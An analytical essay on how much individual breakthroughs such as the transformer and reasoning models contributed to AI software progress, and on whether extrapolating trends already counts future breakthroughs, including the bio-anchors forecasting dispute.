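The transformer brought a larger gain than most ideas do. At threefold progress a year, a 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress and a 352-fold gain a little over five, compared with just under two years for the 7.2-fold figure. But the 77-fold and 352-fold gains are over a plain LSTM, so the gain over an LSTM with attention was smaller.

The transformer is usually compared with the overall trend in software progress, which makes it look more ordinary than it was because the trend includes it. Without the transformer and the change of balance, but with threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokens, the improvements come to about 12.5-fold in eleven years, or 26% a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain would take around 25 years. These numbers are rough, but they show that a smooth-looking trend can contain an idea worth decades of the other progress.

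The gain came quickly by historical standards, but not within months. Unlike backpropagation, the transformer was already competitive in its first version, which was used for translation. Most of the later benefit came as developers increased their compute over several years. They also had to learn how to train very large networks. Christiano said in 2021 that methods developed at one scale usually work badly at much larger scales unless people keep adjusting them.

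The threshold test is the one the transformer comes closest to passing. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM would need about 10²⁹ FLOP to match an early-style transformer trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a good balance of size and data. That is about 1,000 times the level that the largest training runs passed in 2025. The LSTM's real disadvantage would be even greater, because FLOP counts ignore how poorly recurrent networks use parallel chips. The transformer therefore probably made possible some models that nobody could in practice have built with LSTMs.

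There was also a hardware overhang when the transformer was introduced in 2017. The original training runs were so small that a well-funded company could have trained a much larger model almost at once. But it took three years to reach the scale of GPT-3, during which developers had to raise the money and convince themselves that the results would justify it.

The transformer clearly fails the feedback test. The translation systems of 2017 could not help anyone design a better network. Transformers now write code and contribute to AI research, but only after years of scaling and many other improvements.

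### If the transformer had come later

The commenter who disagreed with Christiano was mainly concerned with a world in which nobody had found the transformer. Without it, the commenter argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement and given up on scaling. Computing power would have kept getting cheaper, so the later someone found the transformer, the larger the overhang would have been. The formula for G supports this, since the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

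But part of the argument undermines itself, since companies bought enormous numbers of AI chips largely because transformers kept improving with scale. If recurrent networks had disappointed them, they would have bought far fewer. Ordinary progress in chips would still have created some overhang, though probably much smaller than one estimated from today's data centres.

A long delay is also hard to imagine. Christiano asked what was supposed to be missing from this alternative history, given that LSTMs with attention were already popular. For the transformer to stay undiscovered, many researchers would have had to use attention for years without trying to remove the recurrence. We can't find out what they would have done instead "by simply looking", as he put it, because the transformer's success drew people away from the alternatives.

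A late transformer would also have been built on a weaker base of recurrent networks and other less capable systems, so even a several-thousandfold jump in efficiency might only have taken AI to something like the language models of the early 2020s. That would have been a severe discontinuity, and governments and safety researchers would have had little time to adjust, but the resulting systems would still have needed a great deal of work to reach human level.

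A successor to the transformer would arrive when AI systems already do useful research and companies have data centres that can supply more than a million times the compute used for the original model. The transformer's gradual effect, like backpropagation's, is therefore poor evidence about how quickly an equally large idea would take effect now.

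## What data, small improvements and reasoning models added to the trend

No design has displaced the transformer since 2017, but AI software has kept improving. Much of the later progress, perhaps most, comes from better training data. Researchers have also made many smaller changes to models and training methods. Since September 2024, AI companies have had a bigger idea to build on: training models to reason at length before they answer.

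### The case for data

Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the training data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers used more text and chose it to suit the tasks they cared about. It included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better at answering questions on rarely tested subjects, such as the contents of obscure old forum posts.

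AI companies spend heavily on such data. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they use detailed copies of websites such as Airbnb for models to practise on. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025.

Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements, but suggests a simple experiment in which researchers would train an old and a new type of model on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han later did something close to this with small models. They combined seven model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with seven public datasets. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the makers of the newest had trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to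 improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not a fair measure for models trained on different texts.

Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from the models, so data supplied about two thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. When they compared the 2019 model and data directly with those of 2025, they found an improvement of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas fully independent gains would multiply to 44-fold. The two gains therefore seem to overlap a good deal, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Their evidence is that separate model and data effects explain 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one level of compute, which doesn't guarantee that the compute savings multiply.

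The two-thirds share could be too high or too low. Data may matter less for large models. Poor text does more harm to a small network, which has little capacity, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything and would run short of text if developers filtered too strictly. Many changes to model design also help more at large scale, because they stop long training runs from failing or make it practical to use more chips. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data (text that AI systems generate for training) and material written by experts, which are probably important at the leading companies.

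Better data should also affect some measures of progress more than others. It helps most with the tasks developers chose it for, which tend to be the ones in benchmarks. Byrnes says it does little to reduce a model's loss on a fixed body of ordinary text. If so, better data can't explain much of the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found using loss, but it could explain a good part of the sixfold yearly rate they found using benchmarks.

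Improvements from filtering will eventually run out. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can only improve the selection so much. Further progress would then depend on new material from experts or AI systems.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data makes it hard to separate gains from data and gains from method. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from games against itself. Those games were its training data, but the program could produce useful ones only because of its learning method. The commenter would therefore count most gains from synthetic data as algorithmic. By contrast, Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer because the quantity includes data.

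Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. The commenter objects that distillation should give only a one-time gain, because once every company distils its small models, those models improve only as fast as the large ones.

Byrnes answers with the example of one developer who distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion weights, and another who later distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might get the same scores, because distilling from a stronger model makes up for the smaller size. The later one needs only 40% as much compute per token, although nobody has improved the distillation method. The saving comes from progress in the largest models, so it can't also be the cause of that progress.

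### Five kinds of progress since 2018

Data is one of five kinds of progress that Byrnes distinguishes in language models since the transformer arrived.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the learning method | Mixture of experts, better optimizers | At most about 10-fold since 2018 |
| Handling longer texts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but not quantified |
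| Fitting software to hardware | Faster attention code, less precise arithmetic | 3- to 20-fold on a fixed setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but not quantified |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

The tenfold figure matters most for the trend. Byrnes allows up to threefold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and another twofold for methods that their study left out. These multiply to about nine. Tenfold in eight years is growth of about 33% a year, far below the threefold or more a year that most published estimates imply.

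The figure is rough, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on the subject. He first estimated a three- to fivefold gain, then raised it after readers listed methods he had missed. One reader counted over 40 innovations, many in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and thought that a single new optimizer, Muon, gave about a twofold gain. Others doubted that anyone could tell from experiments with tiny models how much these changes help at full scale.

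The critic with the list also pointed to Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021. Gopher used roughly a tenth of the compute of two families of models from 2023 but did as well as they did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. DeepMind's paper doesn't clearly explain why. Byrnes suspects the data made the difference, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Unpublished methods or better settings could also explain it. Since the older model was the more efficient one, a tenfold gap between developers can have little to do with the passage of time.

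Measurements based on FLOP don't capture the large amount of work it takes to fit software to hardware. As companies connect more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers have to find ways to keep them busy. According to figures that a commenter collected, training runs achieved 30% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed in one 2019 project, 46% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Engineers have mostly kept efficiency from falling, and they can't raise it above 100%.

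Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, software optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600.

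This shows his account is possible, but he chose the factors to fit the total and didn't measure them separately. If we leave out the hardware prices and the optimizations, which don't reduce FLOP, a factor of 40 over seven years remains, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured. But both cases concern small models, so they may miss improvements that help mainly at large scale.

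### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025. He said that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements that act as "compute multipliers". Many are small, at about 1.2-fold, some are about twofold, and occasionally one is about tenfold. He started from the 1.7-fold yearly gain that members of his team had measured in 2020. He thought progress had since sped up and guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

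Small improvements could produce such a rate without any great insight. One twofold improvement and four 1.2-fold improvements multiply to about a 4.1-fold improvement in a year. But a company that measures each improvement separately may overestimate the total, because the gains can overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Byrnes finds a fourfold yearly gain hard to believe. Over seven years, it would add up to about 16,000-fold. Even allowing for slower progress at the start, he thinks Amodei's description implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, while his own estimate is tenfold. At the 1.51-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han found for data, seven years of better data would add a factor of about 18. That would raise Byrnes's estimate to about 180-fold, leaving a factor of about 17 unexplained.

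He suggests double counting as the explanation. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and delays between chips reduce the figure to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same progress twice. Something similar can happen when new chips support less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training software to use it.

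Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not claiming it had been that high for seven years. This is the more natural reading, and it makes the 3,000-fold figure less reliable. Amodei also has access to his company's internal experiments, while Byrnes has never trained a language model. Byrnes is still probably right that changes to the learning method alone haven't improved efficiency fourfold a year since 2018. But that doesn't settle how fast all software progress has been recently.

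### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They differed from earlier models mainly in how OpenAI trained them after pre-training, using a method usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Reasoning models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programs that have to pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its intermediate steps. A program checks the final answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failures less likely. Nobody has to write out a good line of reasoning for the model to copy. Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says that models trained this way learn for themselves to divide a problem into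 smaller calculations and to go back and forth until they solve it.

Reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one success for training to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost never include a success. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made the underlying models good enough to get some answers right. The same method might have achieved very little with the models of 2019.

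Reasoning models also write far more before they give an answer. They can use this extra text as scratch paper to check a result or try another approach. It improves the answers but makes each one more expensive, so part of the cost of the improvement comes when the model is used rather than during training.

### Roughly a tenfold gain

In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models, and used it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. They then compared that figure with the training compute of GPT-4o, which was probably the model OpenAI had started from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, an ordinary model would need about nine times as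 much training compute as GPT-4o to match o1.

Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results, assuming that the newer model was the older one with added reasoning training. Because Claude 3.7 can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could also separate the effect of the training from that of longer thinking. Each contributed a roughly threefold gain.

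The saving in training compute therefore comes with an increase in the compute needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. A compute-equivalent gain that counts only training leaves out this increase.

The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models did better on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, usually by more than five percentage points, but about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Scores hardly rose on a test of creative writing and another of guessing where a photograph was taken. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, which gives reinforcement learning the most feedback to train on, and benchmarks contain many tasks of that kind.

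Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. That is true if the transformer's gain was about sevenfold, but the experiments on scaling imply that it was 77-fold or more, which would make the transformer the larger advance. At threefold progress a year, reasoning's tenfold gain equals about two years of progress, which is too little to start a fast takeoff through its size alone. Reasoning comes closer to passing the feedback test than backpropagation or the transformer did, because reasoning models are especially good at programming, which is a large part of AI research.

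### The trend break of 2024

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 points per year afterwards. METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI also examined, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The trend line bends in April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. This seems to be evidence that they didn't cause the change, but the date may partly reflect how the line was drawn. If a trend jumps and also becomes steeper, a continuous line with one bend has to bend before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about three points in September would move the bend back to April.

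Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this combination. It tested eight types of curve on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. For three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

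The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on programming tasks but allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained models for. Only about a year of earlier data was available, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and progress in other areas may have been steadier.

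Epoch AI's published scores show roughly how much progress came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0 points, and o1-mini scored 136.6 in September. The old rate would have added about two points in that time, so the jump was about five points, or seven months of progress at that rate. Two years later GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which is 29 points above o1-mini. The old rate would have added 16, so the steeper slope had contributed 13 points by then, well over twice as much as the jump.

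One likely reason for the slope is that reinforcement learning started with so little compute. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110 units. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. For a while, companies could therefore use far more reinforcement learning in each model with little increase in total compute. This part of the speed-up can't continue for long with so little added compute, although better methods and more chips could take its place.

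### Two companies, two dates

In November 2026, nostalgebraist observed that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Anthropic's scores from Epoch AI rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

After METR noted the later bend in an assessment of Anthropic, many people attributed it to AI systems helping with AI development. nostalgebraist doubts this, because nobody had explained OpenAI's very similar bend that way, and the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough to cause it. The industry's best scores also haven't sped up twice, which would have left them rising four times as fast as before. Each company has roughly doubled its pace once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning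 training later than OpenAI did.

This reading explains both bends with one cause, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's trend changed well after the company released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The delay makes sense only if Anthropic trained that model with much less reinforcement learning than its later ones, and outsiders don't know whether it did. A second bend at OpenAI, whose staff also use coding agents, would be evidence for the other explanation. OpenAI's best score rose from 161.7 in April 2026 to 166 in September, no faster than before. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling much faster since February 2026, so benchmark scores may miss some of the company's progress.

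### What a line drawn in 2024 would have missed

Reasoning models have affected forecasts more than the tenfold estimate suggests. In April 2024, the best model on Epoch AI's index scored 127.6. Someone who extended the old trend line at 8 points a year would have predicted about 147 for September 2026, 19 points too low. The line would not have reached GPT-6 Astra's score until early 2029.

Knowing about o1 in advance would have helped only a little. Adding its five-point jump to the old line gives 152, still 14 points short. A compute-equivalent gain measured when a method first appears is a single multiple, equivalent to one upward shift of the line. It can't show whether developers can improve the method quickly afterwards, and in this case those later improvements mattered more.

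## Whether extrapolating the trend already counts future breakthroughs

Some forecasters see no need to allow for breakthroughs separately, because they think the trend in software progress already includes them. The transformer was a breakthrough, reasoning models were perhaps another, and both are in the data used to estimate the trend. On this view, extrapolating the trend and then adding a future breakthrough counts that breakthrough twice.

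The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past software progress included breakthroughs as well as small improvements.
2. The measured trend reflects their combined effect.
3. Breakthroughs will keep arriving at about the same rate and size.
4. A forecast that extends the trend therefore already includes future breakthroughs, and adding one counts it twice.

### Which breakthroughs are in the data

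The first premise is true of only some measurements. The language models that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied date from 2012 to 2023, so their threefold yearly rate includes the transformer. It doesn't include backpropagation, which was already in use by 2012. Patel and Han's experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and Byrnes's estimate of at most a tenfold gain from learning methods covers the years since 2018. Neither includes a change as large as the transformer.

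Whether a forecaster double counts breakthroughs therefore depends on which trend they extend. The threefold rate already includes ideas as big as the transformer, so adding another one would count such ideas twice. Byrnes's rate of about 33% a year excludes them, so a forecaster could add one without double counting.

The second premise roughly holds if researchers can express every improvement as a saving in compute. They can for most improvements, although the size of the saving depends on which algorithm they compare against. The premise fails for an idea that lets AI do something the old methods couldn't do with any amount of compute.

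### A worked example

Suppose small improvements make training 1.5 times as efficient each year, and a large insight worth a factor of 50 arrives at random times, on average once every eight years. Spread evenly over eight years, a factor of 50 is about 1.63 a year (50^(1/8)). Training efficiency then grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.63, or about 2.45, a year in the long run.

A forecaster with eight years of data may see something quite different. If the insights arrive independently, the number in any eight years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one.

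| Large insights in eight years | Chance | Total gain | Measured rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 26× | 1.5× |
| One | 37% | 1,280× | 2.45× |
| Two | 18% | 64,000× | 4× |
| Three or more | 8% | 3.2 million× or more | 6.5× or more |

The forecaster has only a 37% chance of measuring the true long-run rate. They have the same chance of seeing no large insights, in which case the extrapolated trend would leave out the effect of such insights.

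Even someone who knew the true rate couldn't use it to predict the next two years. There is a 78% chance that no large insight arrives in that time, in which case efficiency rises only 2.25-fold, and a 22% chance that at least one arrives, in which case it rises at least 112-fold. The true rate of 2.45-fold a year implies a sixfold rise, which is the correct average over many two-year periods (on a logarithmic scale) but never occurs in any one of them. A trend can therefore include breakthroughs on average and still be of little use for predicting the next few years, which are what matter for a fast takeoff.

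In this example, someone who extends the 2.45-fold rate for eight years and then adds another 50-fold insight is double counting. Their predicted 64,000-fold gain requires two large insights, when the average over that period is one. It is fine to forecast breakthroughs separately if one first removes the past ones from the trend, for example by expecting a 1.5-fold gain each year plus a 22% chance of a 50-fold jump within two years.

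### How little a few large events reveal

Real forecasters have to use one or two cases to estimate how often large insights arrive. If they have seen one in eight years, the usual 95% interval for the average rate runs from one every 316 years to one every 17 months. With small gains of 1.5-fold a year, the long-run rate of progress could then be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 23-fold a year. The error ranges in published studies are often narrower because they mainly describe how closely the models fit the trend line, and don't cover the possibility that another decade would have contained two breakthroughs as large as the transformer, or none.

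Every large insight in the example was also the same size, but in reality a few may be far larger than the rest. Suppose we measure each insight by how many years of ordinary small improvements would match it. Suppose also that insights worth at least one year arrive every two years on average, and that doubling the minimum size makes them half as common. Insights worth at least ten years would then arrive about every 20 years, and those worth at least a century about every 200.

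Ten years of data would contain, on average, one insight worth five or more years of progress, and there is a 61% chance that they would contain none worth ten or more. Over a very long time, though, insights worth five to 100 years would add about 1.5 years of progress per calendar year, compared with about 0.8 from those worth one to five. A trend line fitted to a typical decade leaves out most of the progress from the larger insights, so it is usually too low.

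Nobody knows whether insights in AI follow such a pattern. AI Impacts found very large jumps in other technologies, which suggests that such jumps aren't negligible, though its choice of cases probably made them look more common than they are. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer supplied 72% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. That also suggests large jumps aren't negligible, but it is a single case.

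### Late returns on an old idea

A trend can also be too high. Suppose the large insight multiplies efficiency by only two when it appears, but by 50 eight years later, because its advantage grows with compute. The remaining factor of 25, spread over those eight years, is about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with the small improvements, it makes efficiency rise smoothly by about 2.24-fold a year.

One idea from eight years ago is producing nearly half the progress shown by that line, though someone looking at it would probably infer a steady supply of new ideas. The idea produces this progress only because companies keep buying more compute. If they stop, the rate falls to 1.5-fold until someone finds another such idea.

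The transformer seems to have worked partly in this way. Extending its trend is reasonable while compute keeps growing, but the trend then reflects the lasting value of a 2017 breakthrough and isn't evidence that a new one is due.

### Whether breakthroughs will keep arriving

Economists have long modelled innovation much as the worked example does. In the theory of creative destruction, which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt put into mathematical form, advances arrive at random, at an average rate that depends on research spending. Later theories add that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. At that pace, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep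 the flow of advances constant.

Effort in AI has grown much faster than that, which may be why the measured trend has continued. If so, the trend will continue only if effort keeps growing. Neither the number of researchers nor spending on experiments can grow at recent rates forever, unless AI systems take over much of the work.

Lu and colleagues think each breakthrough may also delay the next, because it draws researchers towards the winning method and away from the varied work that the next one would have to come from. They tested this on 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025.

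They first took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly these words were used. The coefficient is zero when every word is used equally often and close to one when a few words account for nearly all the use. It was flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Researchers switched their main subject between AI, computer systems and theory about 919,000 times, and 54% of those switches were into AI.

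Lu and colleagues then counted a noun as an idea once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. New ideas became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and then less common. Each time, the number of ideas in use rose towards a higher ceiling but later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Another such cycle seems to be starting after the arrival of large language models, although they say the period is too short to be sure.

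Nouns are a poor proxy for ideas. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The study also misses most unpublished work in industry, where companies that keep their methods secret have made many of the recent improvements to language models. The three breakthroughs that Lu and colleagues name came in 2012, 2017 and around 2022, so the gaps between them haven't grown.

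If they are nevertheless right, a large breakthrough makes the next one less likely for a while. Extrapolating the trend would then predict the next one too early. The next one could also be more abrupt, because when most researchers work on one approach, a good idea elsewhere can go unnoticed for longer. Meanwhile, companies would continue to build data centres that could run it, leaving a larger hardware overhang when it is found.

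### The dispute over biological anchors

People have already argued over double counting in a real forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when we would have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated compute as the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* divides her method into two questions: how much compute it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

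For the first question, she used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", ranging from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. For the second, she projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts the result at a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

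Yudkowsky attacked the method in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that the date AGI arrives depends on how much hardware there is, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. He also argued that three decades is long enough for a busy field to go through several big paradigm changes, each of which would change how AI uses compute.

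A character called OpenPhil replies that Cotra's model already accounts for future breakthroughs, since it assumes that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that developers will take "an algorithmically different approach" rather than follow the model's route faster, and that nobody can predict how much compute the new approach will need from the trend for the old one.

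He also applied the assumption to the past. If the compute required halves every two to three years, methods from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute AlphaGo used.

The GPT-2 case counts against the assumption. Ho and colleagues directly estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, and even the bottom of their range, 3.3, is more than two. But this may only mean that the assumed rate was too low. A steady trend at their rate of 2.83-fold a year would have produced an eightfold gain in two years, close to the transformer's 7.2.

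The transformer would have broken the trend if its gain was 77-fold, as the scaling experiments suggest for 2017. Efficiency would have to rise 8.8-fold a year to improve that much in two years. At that rate, the total gain would be about a billion-fold over the period for which Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold. Whether the transformer broke the trend or continued it therefore depends largely on the size of its gain, which researchers still can't measure well.

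If a method has stopped improving with compute, no amount of extra compute will make it equal to its successor. In Go, ten years of progress at threefold a year would allow the older methods about 59,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, but they might have had no way to use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. A modern developer would train one larger model instead, but at that time wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work.

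OpenPhil's best reply is that the forecast gives a soft upper limit on the date of human-level AI, because by the time the expensive route is affordable, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one. New paradigms could then only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky objected that this works only if the expensive route leads to human-level AI, which he doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He also conceded that OpenPhil was partly right to complain that he was calling the estimate both meaningless and too late.

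His guess about GPT has turned out badly. Companies have taken transformer-based models far beyond GPT-3, though with much better data and with reasoning training that didn't exist in 2021. His example of mixture of experts has held up better. He said it probably wouldn't lead anywhere but would upset Cotra's calculation if it did. Many developers have since adopted it, and estimates of its gain run from twofold to threefold. Under Cotra's assumption, that gain equals two to five years of progress and would have been a surprise. A forecaster who expected threefold progress a year would have considered it routine, because at that rate it equals only eight months to a year of progress.

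### What went wrong with the forecast

In 2026 Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Human-level AI now looks likely well before the 2050s, and he attributes most of the forecast's error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, which means they tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that difference came from software.

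Differences in the yearly rate greatly change the forecast. By Alexander's account, the gap in the model was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When a critic put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The low number came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which rested on six models. Cotra reduced their rate somewhat because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow test with a clear score than towards transformative AI. She also acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

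In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra distinguished steady, incremental progress from the chance of a "breakthrough" that would make it feasible to train a transformative model when it had been practically impossible. Her yearly rate described the incremental kind. The study behind that rate ended in 2019, before the transformer had much effect on image recognition. So OpenPhil's reply that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress is weaker than it sounds, because the term came from data without a breakthrough as large as those Yudkowsky had in mind.

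Alexander thinks no paradigm shift of that kind has happened yet. He sees only two accelerations in the long record. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. He finds the second interesting but too small to count as a paradigm shift. Yudkowsky had expected AI to arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it, and so far the first has happened.

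Six years without a paradigm shift is weak evidence that shifts are rare. The chance of seeing none in six years is 47% if they come once every eight years on average and 74% if they come once every 20, so six years is too short to distinguish well between these rates. The record is better evidence against the claim that language models would soon stall and make a shift necessary.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified a more general fault before the outcome was clear. He thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many people now expect. Using a range of possible rates would have raised the probability of an early date, without requiring a prediction of which breakthrough would come next.

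### New paradigms as a continuation of the line

Alexander went further in another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He was answering people who believe language models can never reach human level and conclude that human-level AI must be far away. He argues that this doesn't follow, because a new paradigm could arrive soon.

To estimate how soon another breakthrough might come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for T years has a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting at least t more. It therefore has a 50% chance of ending within another T years, and a 25% chance of ending within a third of that time. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so the median wait for something as revolutionary is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For something as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median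 wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

These numbers depend on which breakthrough one starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning models in 2024. From that start, the rule gives a median wait of two years and a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. The list also omits backpropagation, so nothing falls between multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by 1985. The rule is a reasonable way to express near-total ignorance, and it rules out confidence that a new paradigm is decades away, but it adds no evidence about AI.

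Alexander thinks the wait may be shorter than the rule implies. Later ideas may be harder to find, but fields usually gain researchers fast enough to make up for this, and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. Lu and colleagues would answer that many people working on one paradigm don't search as widely as you would expect from their numbers.

The essay's second argument bears more directly on double counting. Alexander says that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after extra compute had stopped improving results under the old one. Companies have little reason to risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If those models stall, there may be a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about. Progress would then resume from where it had stopped, at the old rate.

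This would make extrapolation work even if language models never reach human level, but it is in tension with another point in the same essay. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. He says a paradigm invented in 2030 wouldn't need that time because companies already have enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. If so, a gain that once took five years could appear in a few months, which would be a jump above the old trend line and a clear case of hardware overhang.

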